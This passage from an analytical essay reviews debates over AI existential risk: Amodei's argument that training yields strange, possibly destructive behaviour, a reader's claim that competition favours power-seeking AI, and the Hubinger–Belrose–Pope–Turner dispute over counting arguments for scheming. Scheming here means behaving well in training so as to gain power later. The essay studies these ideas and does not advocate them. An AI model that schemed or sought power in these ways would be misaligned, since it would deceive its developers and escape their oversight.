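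Amodei still thinks AI could become an existential danger, and offers what he calls a more moderate and more robust argument. He argues that training produces many kinds of strange behaviour, and that some will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because of how people treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat everyone else. It might even seek power because it has the personality of someone who enjoys power, without having worked out that power would be useful.

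This argument doesn't need instrumental convergence, and it supports much the same premise as Carlsmith's, that some systems will behave dangerously. It is easier to defend than a claim of inevitability. But the conclusion depends on how much of the strange behaviour is both persistent and destructive enough, which Amodei doesn't estimate. Many of his examples are also only possibilities, so a critic could call this argument vague too, with some justification.

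In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that Amodei had left out the real argument, which consists of two claims. The first is that an AI system that doesn't seek power in some form won't be powerful enough to do what people want from it. The second is that even if somebody builds a powerful system that doesn't seek power, somebody else can build a more powerful one that does, probably with less effort. Neither claim depends on how companies train models today, or on whether the latest version of Claude has a complicated psychology or a nice personality.

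Omohundro made a related prediction in 2013, that military and economic pressure would lead designers to build approximately rational machines. But the reader's argument is a distinct version of the thesis, because its prediction of power-seeking rests on what a system can achieve and what its rivals can build, not on a count of goals.

The claim about powerful systems risks being true by definition. Suppose an AI designs an excellent drug and then lets its owner switch it off. If the reader answers that this AI wasn't really powerful, no example could count against the claim. Testing it requires naming a task in advance, such as designing a working nanofactory, and asking whether a system could do it without seeking dangerous amounts of power. In another discussion, a reader accepted that impressive work requires some power but suggested that each task might need only a limited amount, such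 as laboratory equipment and computing time for experiments.

A comparison between two planners helps with the claim about competition. Let $A$ be all the plans open to a system without scruples, $A'$ the smaller set that a restrained system will consider, and $V$ the value of a plan for the task. Then

$$\max_{a\in A} V(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a\in A'} V(a)$$

The reader's claim is partly right, because a perfect planner never does worse with more plans to choose from. But an unrestrained system has no advantage when the best plan is one that the restrained system would also consider. For example, an AI that refuses to break into other companies' computers loses nothing on a task that doesn't call for breaking in. The unrestrained system's advantage is greatest in open conflict over resources, where the forbidden plans may well be the best ones.

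Even there, the argument depends on somebody building the unrestrained system, either recklessly or in the mistaken belief that they could control it. The system would also have to be strong enough to overcome restrained systems that may already have more computers and government help. The reader might be right about all this, but these are predictions about companies and governments rather than facts about intelligence.

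Another reader defended Amodei by distinguishing two ways of getting things done. One programming agent searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. Another has learned to do the things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world without acting on it, because its training never shaped it to act on that argument. People work in both ways. Putting astronauts on the Moon took a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, but experts in established fields often see what to do without it. This reader thought developers might have considerable freedom to decide how much a future AI reasons from consequences, but he would not want to build a very capable one based on this argument alone.

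The first reader answered that this missed the point. Even if AI systems didn't reason about consequences by default, at least for a while, the reader argued, such reasoning would be extremely powerful, and people should study it in places with fierce competition and no artificial limits. A third participant asked what evidence connected the usefulness of such reasoning in economics to its use in AI. Nobody gave much of an answer.

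The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Amodei denies that training will inevitably produce power-seeking, while the reader thinks competition will eventually produce it, whatever today's training does. Amodei also accepts some of the reader's premises. He writes elsewhere in the essay that the race between AI companies will make it harder to attend to such risks, and that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast.

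It isn't fair to blame him for not refuting an argument he wasn't discussing. But he does call the argument about training "the intellectual basis of predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity". That is wrong, because some people who make such predictions base them on competition, and the reader's complaint is justified on this point.

### Turner, Hubinger and the "real" counting argument

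An AI system schemes if it behaves well in training because it has some other goal and expects good behaviour to help it gain power later. Scheming is a special case of instrumental convergence, since deceiving the developers could serve many goals. This suggests a counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

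Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this reasoning as presented in a report by Carlsmith. They first object that the same counting would lead us to expect networks to memorise their training examples, yet the network trained on addition learned to add. Turner makes the same objection in his 2024 memo, which he wrote after reading a draft of their essay. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

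Evan Hubinger, who had given a talk on how likely such deception is, replied that Belrose and Pope hadn't understood his view. He admitted that some people might make the simpler argument they rebutted, but told them "you're definitely not rebutting my position". He said that the counting arguments he liked "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions". In Aikin and Casey's terms, he was accusing them of attacking a weak man.

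A function is simply what a network does with every possible input. A parameterization is one particular setting of the network's internal numbers, and many settings can produce the same function. Hubinger explained why this matters with computer programs instead of networks. Suppose we write programs by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of $n$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-n}$, and the probability of a function is the total for all the programs $p$ that compute it:

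$$P(f) = \sum_{p \text{ computes } f} 2^{-|p|}$$

Now suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and 20 bits are enough to describe the line. A program that memorises the points needs 50 bits, plus another $k$ bits to specify arbitrary answers everywhere else. There are $2^k$ ways to choose those answers, so there are many more functions that memorise. But each of them has a probability of only $2^{-(50+k)}$, so their total is

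$$2^k \times 2^{-(50+k)} = 2^{-50}$$

The line has a probability of $2^{-20}$, about a billion times greater. Being free to choose arbitrary answers adds nothing to the total, because each choice takes up space in the program. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the line, and the objection about memorising fails against this version of the argument.

But that doesn't show that schemers outnumber honest systems among programs, or among settings of a real network. Hubinger sketched a case that they do, which relied on dividing a network into parts and comparing how many bits it takes to describe them. One of his critics called these assumptions vague intuitions written in symbols. Hubinger agreed that it is tricky to connect low-level properties with something like deception in the mathematical models closest to real neural networks. He also agreed it was fair to ask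 why he hadn't written up a more careful version, and said his time was limited.

Hubinger's talk makes it harder to say that anyone misrepresented him. In it he introduced a counting argument as a way to estimate simplicity, and asked how many models there were of each kind. He compared an AI that shares our values exactly to Christ, and said there was essentially only one such model, because there was only one way to have exactly the same structure as God. That fits a count of functions or goals. If he had been counting parameterizations, there would have been many such models, since many settings of a network's parameters do exactly the same thing. When a critic made this objection, Hubinger replied that the text was the transcript of a talk and that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

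Hubinger told another critic, who had taken him to mean functions, that he wished the critic had been at the talk to ask about it. Somebody had asked almost exactly that, and Hubinger had answered that the two counts were "pretty close", and that when he spoke of the space of models he was usually talking "either about the weight space or about the function space". Belrose and Pope had therefore attacked one of two readings that Hubinger had left open. One defender of their essay thought the count of functions was the strongest version of the argument, and so called it a steelman.

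The critics share some of the blame. A participant in the discussion had read drafts and told both Turner and Pope that Hubinger didn't mean to count functions, and they could have told readers this in one sentence. A reply to Turner's memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, repeated the correction.

In his TurnTrout memo, Turner reports Hubinger's answer and argues that it fails on either reading. If Hubinger was counting parameterizations, he had already agreed that nobody understands them well enough to make such arguments effectively. If he was counting programs, the result has little to do with neural networks. Turner says a better argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible settings leads to scheming. He invites Hubinger and others to supply such an argument, and considers the case closed until they do.

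That demand is mostly fair, since someone who says the real argument is a different one should be willing to present it. But Turner's alternative about programs overlooks Hubinger's explanation that he brought up programs to show a mathematical mistake in the essay, not because they were his real reason for expecting deception. Showing that one objection fails doesn't require proving the original claim.

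Carlsmith, whose report had prompted the dispute, replied to Belrose and Pope by defending a looser version of his argument. He wasn't sure which goals training favours, but he had no strong reason to think it favours honest ones, so he thought the large number of goals that could lead to scheming was a reason to worry. He gave the example of a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, where it is reasonable to suspect that Bob ate at a Chinese one even though he didn't pick at random. His critics replied that their objection applied to this version too, because it still treats ignorance as a reason to spread probability roughly evenly over the possible goals. The restaurant example seems to depend on knowing that Bob has no strong preference. If he had spent the week asking where to find a good pizza, we would learn very little from the number of Chinese restaurants. Developers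 likewise put a lot of effort into steering training towards honest behaviour.

A critic asked Hubinger whether the case from instrumental convergence to catastrophe was unsound for the same reason. He said it does provide meaningful evidence, but that "you have to run the counting argument over algorithms not over functions". This would be a different version of the thesis from Turner's theorems, which count reward functions. The critic doubted that there is any definite fact about which algorithm a network contains, and nobody in the exchange counted algorithms.

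### How the three disputes differ

| Critic | What the critic attacked | What the defender said was meant | Does the complaint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Zador | An evolved urge to survive and dominate | Survival as a means to almost any fixed goal | Yes for the article; no for LeCun's comments |
| Amodei | The claim that training inevitably teaches models to seek power | Powerful systems must seek power, and competition favours those that do | Only where he calls his target the basis of such predictions |
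| Belrose, Pope and Turner | A count of functions | A count of parameterizations or programs | Mostly no, because Hubinger's talk allowed both readings |

LeCun and Zador made the plainest mistake, which was to assume that the worry depended on instinct. Omohundro's paper, published eleven years earlier, and Bostrom's book, published five years earlier, both show that it doesn't. Russell stayed close to those texts, but he sometimes moved from saying that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to preserve itself to saying that it will kill you. The second claim holds only if the machine cares about nothing but coffee.

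Amodei's critic shifted the argument furthest, from how companies train AI to what competition will eventually produce. The critic was free to make that second argument, but it was misleading to present it as the one Amodei should have known he was answering. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who think their AI company's work will destroy the world give them "no standard argument to respond to". Amodei could partly use the same excuse, but he could also have named one author and answered that author's argument.

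Hubinger and the forum reader both gave their preferred version mainly in comments, after a critic had attacked a different one. Anyone who wants to rebut either version will first have to write it out in full, and will probably be told that they have misstated it.
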